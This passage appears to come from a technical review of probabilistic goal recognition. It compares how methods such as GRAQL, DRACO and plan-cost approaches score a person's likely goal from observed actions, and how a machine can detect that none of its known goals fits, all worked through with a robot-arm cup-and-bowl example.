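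Amado and colleagues propose three ways to score goals in GRAQL. Under each one, they choose the goal with the best score. None of the three scores is a likelihood computed from this policy.

*Accumulated utility* adds up the table entries for the observed actions. It needs no policy, but it favours nearby goals. Suppose the cup is three steps away and the bowl ten, and the person takes a step towards the bowl and away from the cup. With an accurate table, that step adds 38.7 to the bowl's score and 65.6 to the cup's, so the cup still scores higher.

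A goal's *divergence point* is the first time the person takes an action whose probability under that goal's policy is 0.1 or less. The goal with the latest divergence point is chosen, and actions after that point are ignored. With the cup and bowl policies from the running example, a "right" followed by nine lefts puts the cup's divergence point at the first input and the bowl's at the second. The bowl is therefore chosen, even though the whole sequence is more than a million times as likely under the cup's policy.

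The remaining score is based on the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions p and q it is the sum of p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)) over all outcomes x. GRAQL compares the goal's policy with a made-up policy that gives every observed action a probability of 1. In each observed state the formula as printed includes only the action the person took, so each term is

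π(a|s, g) log(π(a|s, g)/1) = π log π

This score is zero when π is 1. It also approaches zero as π approaches zero, so an action with probability 1 scores the same as an impossible one. In between, the score is negative and reaches its lowest value, −0.37, when π is about 0.37. GRAQL picks the goal with the smallest total, so it can pick the wrong one. For one "left", the score is −0.31 for the cup and −0.23 for the bowl, which correctly favours the cup. But if the cup's policy were better and gave "left" a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.6, the cup's score would be −0.09 and GRAQL would pick the bowl. Picking the largest total instead would not help, because the original example would then favour the bowl.

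The full KL divergence would not work either. The made-up policy gives zero probability to every action the person did not take, so the divergence is infinite for any goal whose policy gives one of those actions a nonzero probability.

### How GRAQL performed

Even so, the KL score did well in the tests. Amado and colleagues used three puzzles: stacking blocks, the Towers of Hanoi, and moving across a grid. Each puzzle had ten problems with four similar goals, and each problem came in seven versions with different amounts of missing or noisy data, making 210 versions in all. They used a planner to produce the observed behaviour. For the noisy versions, they inserted two bad moves and let the planner find its way back.

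The table gives precision, the share of selected goals that were correct, for GRAQL's scores and for Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 method of comparing plan costs.

| Score | Blocks, 10% seen | Hanoi, 10% seen | Grid, 10% seen | Blocks, 50% seen with noise | Hanoi, 50% seen with noise | Grid, 50% seen with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulated utility | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
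| KL score | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Divergence point | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| Plan costs | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.64 |

The KL score made no mistakes when every action was visible and there was no noise. This may be because π log π ranks single actions correctly as long as all the probabilities are below 0.37, and dividing table entries by their sum tends to give small probabilities when many actions are available. Or the program may compute something other than the printed formula, which is the same in the preprint and the conference version. The bad result for noisy block stacking is harder to interpret because each figure comes from only ten problems.

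With a tenth of the actions visible, the method based on plan costs had the true goal among its top choices in at least nine cases out of ten. Its precision was low because it often returned several goals tied for first place. A tenth of a plan here is about one action, which may well suit several goals equally. A tie is then the right answer, but it still lowers precision.

Amado and colleagues trained each table for only 500 attempts and report that training for 30,000 made little difference to the results. Such short training is convenient for ranking goals, but it makes the tables harder to trust as probabilities of what a person will do, because a half-trained table mostly reflects which actions the program happened to try.

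### A divergence that equals the likelihood

The KL score needs only a small repair. If the two distributions swap places, the divergence from the made-up policy to the goal's policy is

1 × log(1/π(a|s, g)) = −log π(a|s, g)

with all the other terms equal to zero. This is the surprise, and its sum over the observed steps is minus the log-likelihood. For one "left" it is 0.51 for the cup and 2.30 for the bowl, and it falls steadily as the probability of the observed action rises.

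*Planning as Goal Recognition* proves a more general version of this result. It starts with a distribution over everything that someone with goal G might do and updates it with what the observer has seen. The KL divergence from the updated distribution to the original one is the negative log probability of the observations given G.

The proof is that updating removes every outcome that contradicts the observations and scales up all the others by the same factor, one over the probability of the observations. The divergence is the logarithm of that factor. Under the cup policy, seeing "left" removes all sequences that begin with another input and makes the rest 1/0.6 times as probable, so the divergence is log(1/0.6), or 0.51. The divergence is the same whether the distributions cover one action, ten actions or whole plans.

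The theorem requires discrete observations that the observer sees without error. Under those conditions, a divergence-based score of this kind is equivalent to a likelihood and has the same strengths and weaknesses. The paper uses the result to guide a planner's search for a single goal, where it approximates the likelihood by treating facts about the world as independent of one another.

### Continuous actions

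When actions are continuous, as with a joystick, the probability of any exact action is zero, so a policy gives a probability *density* instead. This is the probability per unit of the action, such as per degree of steering angle. The product over steps and the posterior update work as before.

Densities have units, however. Suppose the cup policy is a Gaussian (bell curve) with a mean of 30 degrees left and a standard deviation of 5 degrees. Steering 38 degrees left then has a density of 0.022 per degree, or 1.27 per radian. Changing units multiplies the density by the same factor for every goal, so the posterior stays the same. The log-likelihood of a single goal does change, by a constant at each step, and a fixed threshold on it has the same problem as a fixed threshold on β̂.

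GRAQL's tables cannot handle continuous actions unless someone first divides them into discrete ones. *Online Dynamic Goal Recognition in Gym Environments* (Shamir, Elhadad and colleagues, 2025) presents a software library of goal recognisers. For this reason, the library does not run GRAQL in a continuous maze. It does run DRACO, which Nageris, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2025) designed for continuous problems in *Goal Recognition using Actor-Critic Optimization*.

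For each goal, DRACO trains two neural networks, an actor that outputs a policy and a critic that helps train the actor by estimating how good each state is. The reward at each step is the negative of the distance to the goal. To recognize the goal, DRACO measures how far the observed actions are from each goal's policy, in one of two ways.

The *z-score* is the number of standard deviations between the observed action a and the policy's mean μ:

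z = |a − μ| / σ

The logarithm of a Gaussian density contains the same quantity:

log p(a) = −z²/2 − log σ − ½ log 2π (where π is the number 3.14…)

The last term is the same for every goal. The z-score leaves out log σ, the term that penalises a vague policy. Suppose the bowl's policy has a mean of 30 degrees to the right but, because it has had little training, a standard deviation of 60 degrees. The person who steers 38 degrees to the left is 1.6 standard deviations from the cup's mean and only 1.1 from the bowl's, so the bowl is the better match by z-score. But the probability density of that action is about six times higher under the cup's policy, because the bowl's policy spreads its probability over nearly every direction.

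DRACO also averages z, whereas a Gaussian log-likelihood uses z². This may be an advantage because, under a Gaussian, a single jerk of the hand ten standard deviations from the mean lowers the log-likelihood by 50, which can outweigh all the other evidence. If σ is the same for every goal, ranking goals by the sum of |z| is equivalent to using a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak than a Gaussian and gives extreme actions more probability.

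DRACO's other measure is a *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. For a single observed action, this is the average distance between that action and the actions the policy would choose. DRACO estimates it by drawing one action from the policy at each step, so the same observations can give different scores on different runs. Unlike the z-score, this distance penalizes a policy for a wide spread of actions, but it depends on the units of the action.

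*GRAIL* learns its policies from demonstrations and scores each goal by the average squared distance between the observed actions and those the goal's policy predicts. This ranks goals in the same order as the probability of the observed actions would if every policy were Gaussian with the same standard deviation.

To get probabilities, DRACO averages the chosen distance over all the steps and converts the average Δ for each goal into

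exp(−Δ) / Σ exp(−Δ′)

where the sum runs over all the goals. Nageris and colleagues treat this as the likelihood, although it depends on which other goals are on the list. The averaging has a larger effect on confidence. A log-likelihood is a sum, so the odds keep growing as consistent evidence arrives. With an average they do not: ten lefts give exactly the same posterior as one. If the machine in the running example averaged its log-probabilities in this way, its posterior for the cup after left, straight, left, left would be 0.79 instead of 0.995.

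### How DRACO performed

Nageris and colleagues compared DRACO with GRAQL and with a planner-based recogniser on 540 problems. In some, an agent moved on a small grid, which DRACO received only as images. In the others, a simulated robot arm reached for one of two to four spheres. A different learning algorithm from DRACO's produced the observed behaviour, so DRACO was not simply recognising its own policies.

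On the grid, all the systems were perfect once half of the observations were visible. With the robot arm, DRACO was mostly better than GRAQL, which had to use a discretised version of the task. The z-score did slightly worse than the Wasserstein distance early in training and better after about 150,000 episodes. Nageris and colleagues explain that a policy's standard deviation takes longer to settle than its mean, which fits the example of the vague bowl policy. The Wasserstein distance also did better with noise or with fewer than half of the observations.

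DRACO took about 14 minutes to train, compared with more than 18 hours for GRAQL. Once trained, both needed roughly a tenth of a second to recognise a goal, while the planner-based method took about two seconds.

Nageris and colleagues also report the systems' confidence, defined as the difference in probability between the two most probable goals, divided by the probability of the first. On the grid this averaged 71% for DRACO and 9% for GRAQL, which they count as a strength of DRACO. This is doubtful, because the size of the gap depends on the scale of the distances that go into the exponential, and nobody adjusted that scale to match how often the systems were right. On the grid with lava in the way, DRACO's confidence was 81% when given a tenth of the observations, and it identified the true goal in six out of ten problems. Given 30% of the observations, it identified the true goal in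 nine out of ten, but its confidence fell to 64%.

### Impossible actions

With a plain sum of log-probabilities, a goal's likelihood becomes zero if the person takes an action that the goal's policy gives a probability of zero, and no later evidence can raise it. Learned policies produce zeros easily; in GRAQL's tables, for example, any action that never led to a reward during training has a value of zero.

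*Multi-Agent Goal Recognition with Team- and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas, Ramos and Meneguzzi, 2026) keeps the plain sum but replaces any probability below 10⁻¹⁰ with 10⁻¹⁰. Its system observes several agents at once and infers which agents are working together and what each team's goal is. The policy is a single neural network that takes the goal as an input, because using a separate network for each goal would be unmanageable. In the paper's test, four agents in two teams build stacks of blocks. Each team has 1,092 possible goals, which gives more than seven million combinations of teams and goals.

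The system identified the right teams and goals by the end of all twenty recorded trajectories, including those in which up to a fifth of the steps were random. It found the teams after 1.6 steps on average, but without noise it needed 6.4 of the 7 steps to find the goals, by which point the stacks were nearly complete. Thomas and colleagues call their sample of five trajectories per noise level small.

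A floor of 10⁻¹⁰ still imposes a severe penalty. Suppose the cup policy in the running example gave "right" a probability of zero and the bowl policy gave it 0.1. One accidental "right" would then multiply the odds for the bowl by a billion, and it would take twelve lefts to cancel that. Clipping also makes the probabilities add up to slightly more than one.

Mixing the policy with random choice avoids both problems. If there are n possible actions, the machine uses

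(1 − ε) π(a|s, g) + ε/n

With three inputs and ε = 0.03, no input has a probability below 0.01, and "left" under the cup policy only drops from 0.6 to 0.592. The accidental "right" now multiplies the odds for the bowl by about ten, which two "left" inputs can outweigh. The designer still has to choose ε, which is the share of inputs that the person is expected to make at random, whatever their goal.

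## When do the two methods agree?

Comparing plan costs and multiplying action probabilities give exactly the same likelihood if each action has only one possible result, a trajectory's cost is the sum of its step costs, and the policy comes from a Boltzmann distribution over whole trajectories. Most working recognisers fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

### Why the sums cancel

For a given goal, let Z(s) be the sum of exp(−β × cost) over every trajectory that leads from state s to the goal. At the goal itself nothing remains to be done, so Z is 1. Every other trajectory begins with some action a, which costs c(s, a) and leads to a next state s′. Grouping the trajectories by their first action gives

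Z(s) = Σ exp(−β c(s, a)) Z(s′)

where the sum runs over the actions available in s. Each term, divided by the total, is the probability that a trajectory drawn from the Boltzmann distribution begins with that action:

π(a|s) = exp(−β c(s, a)) Z(s′) / Z(s)

This policy is usually called *soft-optimal*. Every route that an action makes available adds to the action's value, whereas under an optimal policy only the best route counts.

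Now multiply the probabilities of the actions along a path through states s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on:

[exp(−β c₁) Z(s₂)/Z(s₁)] × [exp(−β c₂) Z(s₃)/Z(s₂)] × …

Z(s₂) appears once on top and once underneath, and so does every other Z except the first and the last. They all cancel, which leaves

P(actions so far | goal) = exp(−β × cost so far) × Z(now) / Z(start)

This is the expression from which Zurek and colleagues derive their cost-based estimate of β, so the two likelihoods are the same.

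A small map shows the cancellation in numbers. From the start, the arm can move to point A or point B at a cost of 1. Two routes lead from A to the cup, costing 1 and 2, and one route leads there from B, costing 2. With β = 1:

| Route | Total cost | Probability as a whole route | Probability as a product of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| through A, short | 2 | 0.576 | 0.788 × 0.731 = 0.576 |
| through A, long | 3 | 0.212 | 0.788 × 0.269 = 0.212 |
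| through B | 3 | 0.212 | 0.212 × 1 = 0.212 |

Taking logarithms shows what the surprise of an action measures. Define a soft cost V(s) = −ln Z(s)/β, which is close to the cost of the cheapest plan when β is large and lower than that when many plans are available. The total surprise is then

β × (cost so far + V(now) − V(start))

The total surprise is β times an excess cost, calculated with soft costs instead of the costs of the lowest-cost plans. A system that adds up surprise therefore measures excess cost, even if it was never given the costs.

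Several fields use this result. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) uses it to model taxi drivers' routes. In transport economics, *A link based network route choice model with unrestricted choice set* (Fosgerau, Frejinger and Karlstrom, 2013) derives a Boltzmann-type choice among infinitely many complete paths from a model of a driver who chooses one road at a time. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) gives the cancellation line by line for problems with a time limit.

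Without a time limit, the sums can be infinite, since a person could wander in circles for any length of time before reaching the cup. On a large open grid with four possible moves, each costing 1, there are about 4ⁿ walks of n steps, each with a weight of exp(−βn). The total is infinite if β is below about 1.39, the natural logarithm of 4, which leaves the policy undefined. Discounting later costs causes another problem. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) preserves the cancellation by raising the probability of each later action to a smaller power, but the resulting values no longer sum to one over all trajectories.

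### Counting only the cheapest plan

Summing over all plans takes a lot of computation, so Ramírez and Geffner keep only the lowest-cost plan that fits the observations and the lowest-cost plan that does not. In their example of the error this can cause, a goal has four plans of equal cost and only one fits the observations. The two plans they keep have the same cost, so the likelihood is 0.5, but summing over all four plans gives 0.25.

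The error changes the posterior when goals differ in how many plans they have. Suppose the cup has four plans of equal cost and the bowl has two, and one plan for each fits what the person has done. The cost difference gives both goals a likelihood of 0.5, so the posterior for the cup is one half. The sums give likelihoods of 0.25 for the cup and 0.5 for the bowl, so the posterior for the cup is one third. The bowl is more probable because the observed actions are more likely if the bowl is the goal.

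Raising β brings the two methods closer together when the competing plans have slightly higher costs, but not when they are tied. Suppose one plan has a cost of 10 and fits the observations, while a hundred plans have a cost of 11 and do not. With β = 1, the cost difference gives a likelihood of 0.73 and the sum gives 0.026, because the hundred slightly worse plans together outweigh the best one. With β = 10, both calculations give more than 0.99. Ramírez and Geffner accordingly defend their shortcut for cases where lower-cost plans are much more probable than higher-cost ones and the best plans are not tied. Zhang and colleagues still use the shortcut, keeping only the most probable execution on each side of their comparison.

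Laplace's method, which Zurek and colleagues use, includes the trajectories close to the best one but misses separate routes. If a box stands between the arm and the cup and the two ways round it are equally good, the method counts only one of them at the start, so the likelihood it gives for going round the left is about twice what it should be.

### Normalising at each step

Many policies look soft-optimal but are not. For example, the Boltzmann model for single actions counts only the best way to finish after each action and normalises in each state, so it weights routes differently from a Boltzmann distribution over whole trajectories.

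Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference with three equally good paths from A to B. One direction out of A follows path 3, and the other leads to a fork between paths 1 and 2. A distribution over whole paths gives each a probability of one third. The step-by-step policy splits its probability evenly at A and again at the fork, so path 3 gets 50% and the others get 25% each. On the return trip from B to A, the same policy gives the three paths different probabilities. If a route consists of ten such stretches and the driver takes path 3 each time, the step-by-step policy makes the route about 58 times as probable as the distribution over whole paths does.

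Ziebart and colleagues compared the two models on more than 100,000 miles of GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Each model's most probable route overlapped with the driver's actual route for a similar share of the distance, 78.8% for the whole-path model and 77.3% for the step-by-step model. The probabilities differed much more. The average log-probability of a trip was −6.85 under the whole-path model and −7.91 under the step-by-step model, so a typical trip was almost three times as probable under the first. Either model could therefore be used to guess the route, but the choice affects measures of confidence, because they depend on the probabilities.

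This does not show that people choose among whole paths. *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms* (2022) shows that when β is very large, the summed policy chooses each action in proportion to a weighted count of the optimal trajectories that begin with it. Suppose the cup is one square to the left and nine squares ahead on a grid, and the arm can move only left or ahead. Only one of the ten shortest routes begins with a left move, so the summed policy gives "left" a probability of 0.1. The step-by-step policy gives it 0.5, because either move is on a shortest route. A person steering an arm probably would not delay moving left just because there are more routes in which the left move comes later.

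Summing over paths also gives extra weight to near-duplicates, such as two routes that differ by a single side street. Fosgerau and colleagues proposed a correction for this called link size, and *A nested recursive logit model for route choice analysis* compares it to an older correction for overlapping paths. Each of the two policies is a hypothesis about how people decide, and the best way to test them is with recordings of the people concerned.

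### Actions with uncertain results

The cancellation requires each action to lead to one certain state. When outcomes depend on chance, Ziebart and colleagues approximate by keeping the formula for whole trajectories and multiplying by the probability of each outcome. This assumes that chance has little effect on how people behave. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows how the approximation fails, using an agent that can take a long but safe path or a risky shortcut.

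An example with the robot arm works the same way. The person can reach the cup by a careful route that costs 3, or by a shortcut that costs 1 but knocks the cup over half the time, at a further cost of 100. With β = 1, the careful route has a weight of exp(−3), or 0.050. The shortcut has a weight of ½ exp(−1), or 0.184, if it succeeds, and practically zero if it fails. After normalising, the successful shortcut has a probability of 0.79. No one could achieve this, since only half of all attempts at the shortcut succeed. The formula treats success as something the person can choose at a small cost.

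The careful route gets a probability of only 0.21, so it looks like a poor way to reach the cup. To get the right answer, the machine has to average over each action's outcomes before comparing actions. The shortcut then has an average cost of 51, and the careful route has a probability of almost exactly one.

When outcomes are uncertain, the excess cost reflects luck as well as the person's decisions. Suppose a worn joystick sometimes moves the arm right when the person pushes left. A cost-based model given only the arm's path counts the slip as waste and lowers the likelihood of the cup. A policy-based model given the joystick input evaluates an ordinary push left. In the formula, the product of action probabilities contains an extra term for each step, β times the difference between the soft cost of the state that followed and the average soft cost of the states that could have followed.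 This term removes both the penalty for bad luck and the credit for good luck.

### Habits

The two methods still disagree when the policy comes from recordings of a person whose behaviour the designer's cost function does not describe. *GRAIL* gives the example of someone who walks from home either to a grocery store in the northeast or to work in the southeast. The person can reach the store equally fast by going north then east or east then north, but nearly always goes north first because that route passes through a park. One day the observer sees the person walk east.

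A model based on travel time assigns about equal probability to both destinations. Suppose that in the recordings, the person starts east on one in ten trips to the store and on half of the trips to work. A policy learned from these recordings then makes work five times as likely as the store.

A better cost, such as one that discounts streets in the park, would solve this problem. Any policy that eventually reaches its goal can be written as a cost. If the cost of each action is its surprise, −ln π(a|s), and β is 1, then the terms exp(−cost) in each state are the action probabilities. These sum to one, so Z is 1 everywhere and the soft-optimal policy is the original one. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) uses a closely related identity to recover rewards from demonstrations, in a setting where each step adds a piece of text and so has a deterministic result.

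But a cost obtained this way only rewrites the policy as a separate number for every action in every state. We can't tell from it that the person likes parks. Many different costs also lead to the same policy. Suppose we assign zero to the goal and an arbitrary number to every other state, then add to the cost of each step the number of the state where it ends minus the number of the state where it begins. The numbers for the intermediate states cancel along the path, just as the Zs did, so the cost of every route from a given state to the goal changes by the same amount.

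### Ranking goals from the current location

Masters and Sardina prove that in path planning, if the start is known, the current location is enough to rank the goals, regardless of the path taken between them. The path so far adds the same amount to every goal's excess cost, so it doesn't affect the ranking. Goals can therefore be compared by the lowest cost of reaching each one from the current location minus the lowest cost of reaching it from the start.

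Suppose the arm starts 10 cm from both the cup and the bowl, and is now 6 cm from the cup and 9 cm from the bowl.

| | Cup | Bowl |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest cost from here, minus cheapest cost from the start | −4 | −1 |
| Excess cost if the arm travelled 5 cm to get here | 1 | 4 |
| Excess cost if the arm travelled 50 cm to get here | 46 | 49 |

The cup leads by 3 in every row. The proof works only if the location fully describes the state. It would fail in a kitchen, where an observer who sees only the cook's latest action doesn't know which ingredients are already in the pot.

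The result also lets an observer calculate in advance how close to a goal a person must be before that goal is certain to rank first. Masters and Sardina call this distance the radius of maximum probability. For two goals with equal priors, the radius around one goal is half of (the distance between the goals + the distance from the start to that goal − the distance from the start to the other goal). If the cup and the bowl are 12 cm apart and each is 10 cm from the start, the radius around the cup is (12 + 10 − 10)/2, or 6 cm. Any point less than 6 cm from the cup is more than 6 cm from the bowl, so the cup must rank first there.

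Even when the two methods rank the goals the same way, they can assign them different probabilities. With β = 1, Ramírez and Geffner's likelihood formula turns excess costs of 1 and 4 into a posterior of 0.94 for the cup, and excess costs of 46 and 49 into 0.95. If a programmer saves time by putting −4 and −1 into the same formula, as the single-observation method does, the posterior is 0.57. The cup still ranks first, but the change in arithmetic removes most of the confidence in it.

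For soft-optimal policies there is a stronger result. When each step costs the same whatever the goal is, the factor exp(−β × cost so far) is common to all the goals, and Bayes' rule cancels it:

P(goal | actions so far) ∝ P(goal) × Z(now) / Z(start)

Here Z is computed separately for each goal. The whole posterior, not just the ranking, now depends only on the start and current location. Ziebart and colleagues use this formula to predict where a taxi is going. In one of their examples with five possible destinations, a taxi heads west, which is a very inefficient way to reach the three destinations in the east, so the posterior is split between the other two, mainly according to their priors.

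The cup and bowl policies in the running example have the same property. A "left" and a "right" cancel out, so the odds depend only on the arm's net sideways movement. Missing observations don't matter in such cases, as long as the machine has the arm's current position and the arm could not have passed through one of the goals unseen.

The path matters again if the same steps are worse for some goals than for others. Someone carrying a full cup to a table has a reason to avoid a bumpy route that someone carrying an empty bowl lacks, so the choice of route is itself evidence of the person's goal.

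Absolute fit depends on the path even when the posterior does not, because the factor that cancels from the posterior remains in each goal's likelihood. In the example above, the arm that travelled 50 cm has the same posterior under a soft-optimal policy as the arm that travelled 5 cm. But its excess cost for the cup is 46 instead of 1, so with β = 1 the likelihood is lower by a factor of exp(45). Masters and Sardina acknowledge that someone who walks directly to an airport gate arguably deserves a higher probability for that gate than someone who has zigzagged between all the others, and that their method cannot make this distinction. If the zigzags were equally wasteful for every gate, they should not affect the posterior, but they are a reason to doubt that the person is heading for any gate at all.

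### What each method needs and what it costs to run

Where the likelihoods agree, the choice between the methods depends on what the designer can supply and when the machine has time to compute.

| | Planning during observation | Soft-optimal policy computed from a cost | Policy learned from recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed for each goal | a cost | a cost | demonstrations |
| Needs a model of what actions do | yes | yes | no, if it only imitates |
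| Work in advance | little or none | sums over all states | training |
| Work for each new observation | one or two plans per goal | one lookup per goal | one network evaluation per goal |
| After a change of layout | plan again | compute the sums again | usually record and train again |

Ramírez and Geffner's method has to solve two planning problems for each of the twenty words in their block-stacking test, 40 in all. Masters and Sardina's simpler difference takes less than half the time to compute because it leaves out the harder problem, which is finding the optimal plan that avoids the observations.

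A program computes a soft-optimal policy by working backwards from the goal and updating Z for every state many times. Ziebart and colleagues could do this for Pittsburgh's road network, which they represented with over 300,000 road segments and 900,000 transitions, although they considered only reasonably good paths to save time. The computation is infeasible for an arm with seven joints, which would have 10¹⁴ states even if each joint could take only 100 positions.

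A learned policy avoids both planning and computing sums during recognition. The simplest version of *GRAIL* learns entirely from recorded demonstrations, while two others also interact with the environment during training. All three then score a new trajectory by evaluating one network per goal. However, every new goal needs its own demonstrations and training.

The main advantage of a cost is that it can apply in places where nobody has made recordings. Ziebart, Ratliff and colleagues (2009), in *Planning-based Prediction for Pedestrians*, learned a cost from features of the surroundings, and report that it generalises to physical changes in the environment and to entirely different environments. If someone puts a box between the arm and the cup, a planner finds a way round it, so the detour doesn't count as wasted movement. A policy trained on an empty table may give the first step of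 that detour a very low probability, which lowers the machine's confidence that the cup is the goal even though the person is reaching for it sensibly.

A learned cost function transfers only the preferences that its features describe. A walker's preference for parks will transfer to another city if the cost function includes a feature for parks, but not if it includes only travel time. If the layout changes only occasionally, a designer can learn a cost function from recordings and recompute the policy after each change, which keeps recognition fast without new demonstrations.

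## How can a machine tell that none of the known goals fits?

The posterior doesn't show whether the true goal is missing from the machine's list. To detect this, the machine needs a measure of absolute fit. Cost-based models use β̂ for this. For policies, there are several possible measures, which can give conflicting results for the same ten inputs.

### Why the posterior cannot show it

In the earlier example, the person wants the unlisted plate and gives two lefts and eight straights. The likelihood is 0.6² × 0.3⁸ = 0.000024 for the cup and 0.1² × 0.3⁸ = 0.00000066 for the bowl, so the posterior for the cup is 0.973. The posterior would still be 0.973 if both likelihoods were a million times smaller.

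More evidence makes the machine more confident in a wrong goal. If the person's inputs continue in the same proportions, every ten inputs multiply the odds for the cup by 36, and after twenty inputs its posterior is 0.999. In the long run, the posterior approaches 1 for whichever known policy best predicts the person's inputs, however poor that prediction is.

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2019), in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, point out the same weakness in programs that keep a list of possible behaviours for another agent. Such lists do work under a condition known from game theory. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, recall Kalai and Lehrer's theorem that a player's predictions of the others become arbitrarily accurate if the player's beliefs give some probability to every event that can happen. The cup and bowl policies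 can fail this condition even though neither gives any single input a probability of zero, because the condition also covers endless sequences of inputs. A sequence in which 80% of the inputs are "straight" has probability zero under both policies, because both predict 30%.

In the expert case study by Zurek and colleagues, the posterior for a wrong goal quickly went to 1 while β̂ stayed low. The study also included trials with a person at the controls. The robot knew a green goal and a purple one, and an expert used a keyboard to steer the arm to a red goal that the robot did not know. β̂ was slightly higher for the green goal, which was closer to the path, but it never rose above 1, so the robot left the expert in full control. The result was almost identical when the unknown task was pouring from a cup.

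The posterior and β̂ can both be right. Suppose that after ten steps in two dimensions the excess cost is 40 for green and 60 for purple. With β fixed at 1, the odds for green are exp(20), or nearly 500 million to one. But β̂ is 20/80 = 0.25 for green and 20/120 = 0.17 for purple, so the path is a poor route to either goal. Zurek and colleagues note that the posterior would favor no goal only if the person's movements happened to be equally unlikely under every known goal.

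### Testing the cup policy on ten inputs

Some parts of a measure of fit based on action probabilities have been published, namely methods for re-estimating β and a general test of whether a policy produced a series of actions. The comparison of average surprise with entropy below and all the numbers for the plate were worked out for this example, not taken from a published recogniser.

Under the cup policy, a left has a surprise of 0.51 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), a straight 1.20 and a right 2.30. The person's ten inputs average (2 × 0.51 + 8 × 1.20)/10, or 1.07. Someone following the cup policy would average 0.6 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.1 × 2.30, or 0.90, which is the policy's entropy. Over ten inputs, chance typically moves the average by about 0.18, its standard error. The gap here is only 0.17, so the cup fits by this measure. The bowl doesn't fit, because its average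 surprise is 1.42, about three standard errors too high. If a policy varies with the state, the machine can compare the total surprise with the sum of the policy's entropies in the states the person passed through.

Another option is to re-estimate β. The machine raises every probability in the policy to the power β and rescales the results to sum to one:

π_β(a|s) = π(a|s)^β / Σ π(a′|s)^β

At β = 1 the policy is unchanged. If the policy came from a Boltzmann model, the exponent multiplies the β already in it. The refitted β has no units, unlike β̂ from costs, and a value of 0.5 means the person was half as exact as the policy assumes.

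The best β is the one that makes the observed inputs most probable. Setting the derivative of the log-likelihood to zero gives the condition that

observed total of −ln π = total of −ln π expected under π_β

For the cup, β = 0.55 satisfies it. The adjusted probabilities are then 0.49, 0.33 and 0.18, and inputs drawn from them would have an average surprise of 1.07 under the original policy. For the bowl, even random inputs would average only 1.34, less than the observed 1.42. Only a negative β could match the observed value, and it would describe someone who avoids what a person wanting the bowl would do. If the machine excludes negative values, the bowl's β is zero.

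The standard error of the cup's estimate is about 0.5, so 0.55 doesn't differ reliably from 1. This agrees with the first measure, as it must, because the condition above depends on the inputs only through their total surprise.

The machine can also simply count the inputs. The cup policy predicts six lefts, three straights and one right, and the person gave two, eight and none. The chi-square statistic squares each difference, divides it by the predicted count and adds up the results:

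(2 − 6)²/6 + (8 − 3)²/3 + (0 − 1)²/1 = 12

Since the three counts must sum to ten, the statistic has two degrees of freedom. By the standard formula, chance would produce a value of 12 or more about once in 400 attempts. That formula is unreliable for counts this small, but adding up the exact probabilities still gives only about once in 190. The test therefore rejects the cup policy. It also rejects the bowl policy, which has a chi-square of 15.3.

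### Why the measures disagree

Average surprise reduces each input to a single number, so departures from the expected inputs can cancel when they move the average in opposite directions. The eight straights raise the average slightly, because a straight is only a little more surprising than the cup policy's average input. The absence of rights, the most surprising input, lowers it. If these proportions held, the gap would take about 45 inputs to reach two standard errors.

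Average surprise and a refitted β would miss some behaviour that fits none of the known goals, however long the machine watches. For example, a person who goes left 44% of the time, straight 56% and never right has an average surprise of exactly 0.90 and a refitted β of 1. Counting how often the person takes each action would usually reveal the mismatch within about twenty inputs.

Counts, too, can miss a mismatch when the policy changes from step to step. Suppose a policy gives "left" a probability of 0.9 on odd steps and "right" a probability of 0.9 on even steps, but a person goes right on odd steps and left on even ones. The total numbers of lefts and rights match the prediction, but the average surprise is 2.30 instead of the expected 0.33, which reveals the mismatch almost at once. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy give this as a reason not to rely on overall frequencies, since most policies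 change with the situation.

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's own test avoids the problem by simulating actions. At each step, the program draws actions from the policy under test, in the same situation the person was in. It then scores the person's actions and the simulated ones in the same way, and checks whether the person's score looks like one of the simulated scores. The scoring method must give the true policy the best score on average. A single score usually misses some differences between policies, so the test combines several. For the arm, these could include surprise and counts.

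The program divides the height of the fitted curve at the person's score by its height at the peak, and returns the result as a p-value. On a bell curve, rejecting the policy whenever this number is below 0.05 would reject a true policy only about 1.4% of the time, so rejection takes stronger evidence than the 5% implied by a p-value threshold of 0.05.

A more basic difficulty is that a policy can be wrong even when the goal is right. Ten lefts in a row have a chi-square of 6.7 under the cup policy. By the standard formula, someone following that policy would exceed this value less than 4% of the time. The value is high because the policy predicts some straights and rights, and this person made none. But that is no reason to conclude that they don't want the cup, since they are steering towards it more precisely than the policy assumes.

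### Adding an "unknown goal" to the list

A machine can use Bayes' rule to test whether any of the known goals fits if its list includes an alternative to compare them with. It adds an entry called "unknown goal", gives it a policy that spreads probability over many actions, and updates the entry's probability like the others.

The obvious broad policy gives each input a probability of one third. With equal priors, the posterior after the ten inputs is then 0.57 for the cup, 0.41 for the unknown goal and 0.02 for the bowl. The cup is still the most probable goal, though its probability is much lower than 0.973. The problem is that this policy describes a person who steers at random, while someone heading for a plate steers consistently toward a goal that is not on the list.

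A better entry describes a person with some fixed habit that the machine has yet to learn. It can start with equal probabilities and adjust them as inputs arrive, giving each input a probability of

(times seen so far + 1) / (inputs so far + 3)

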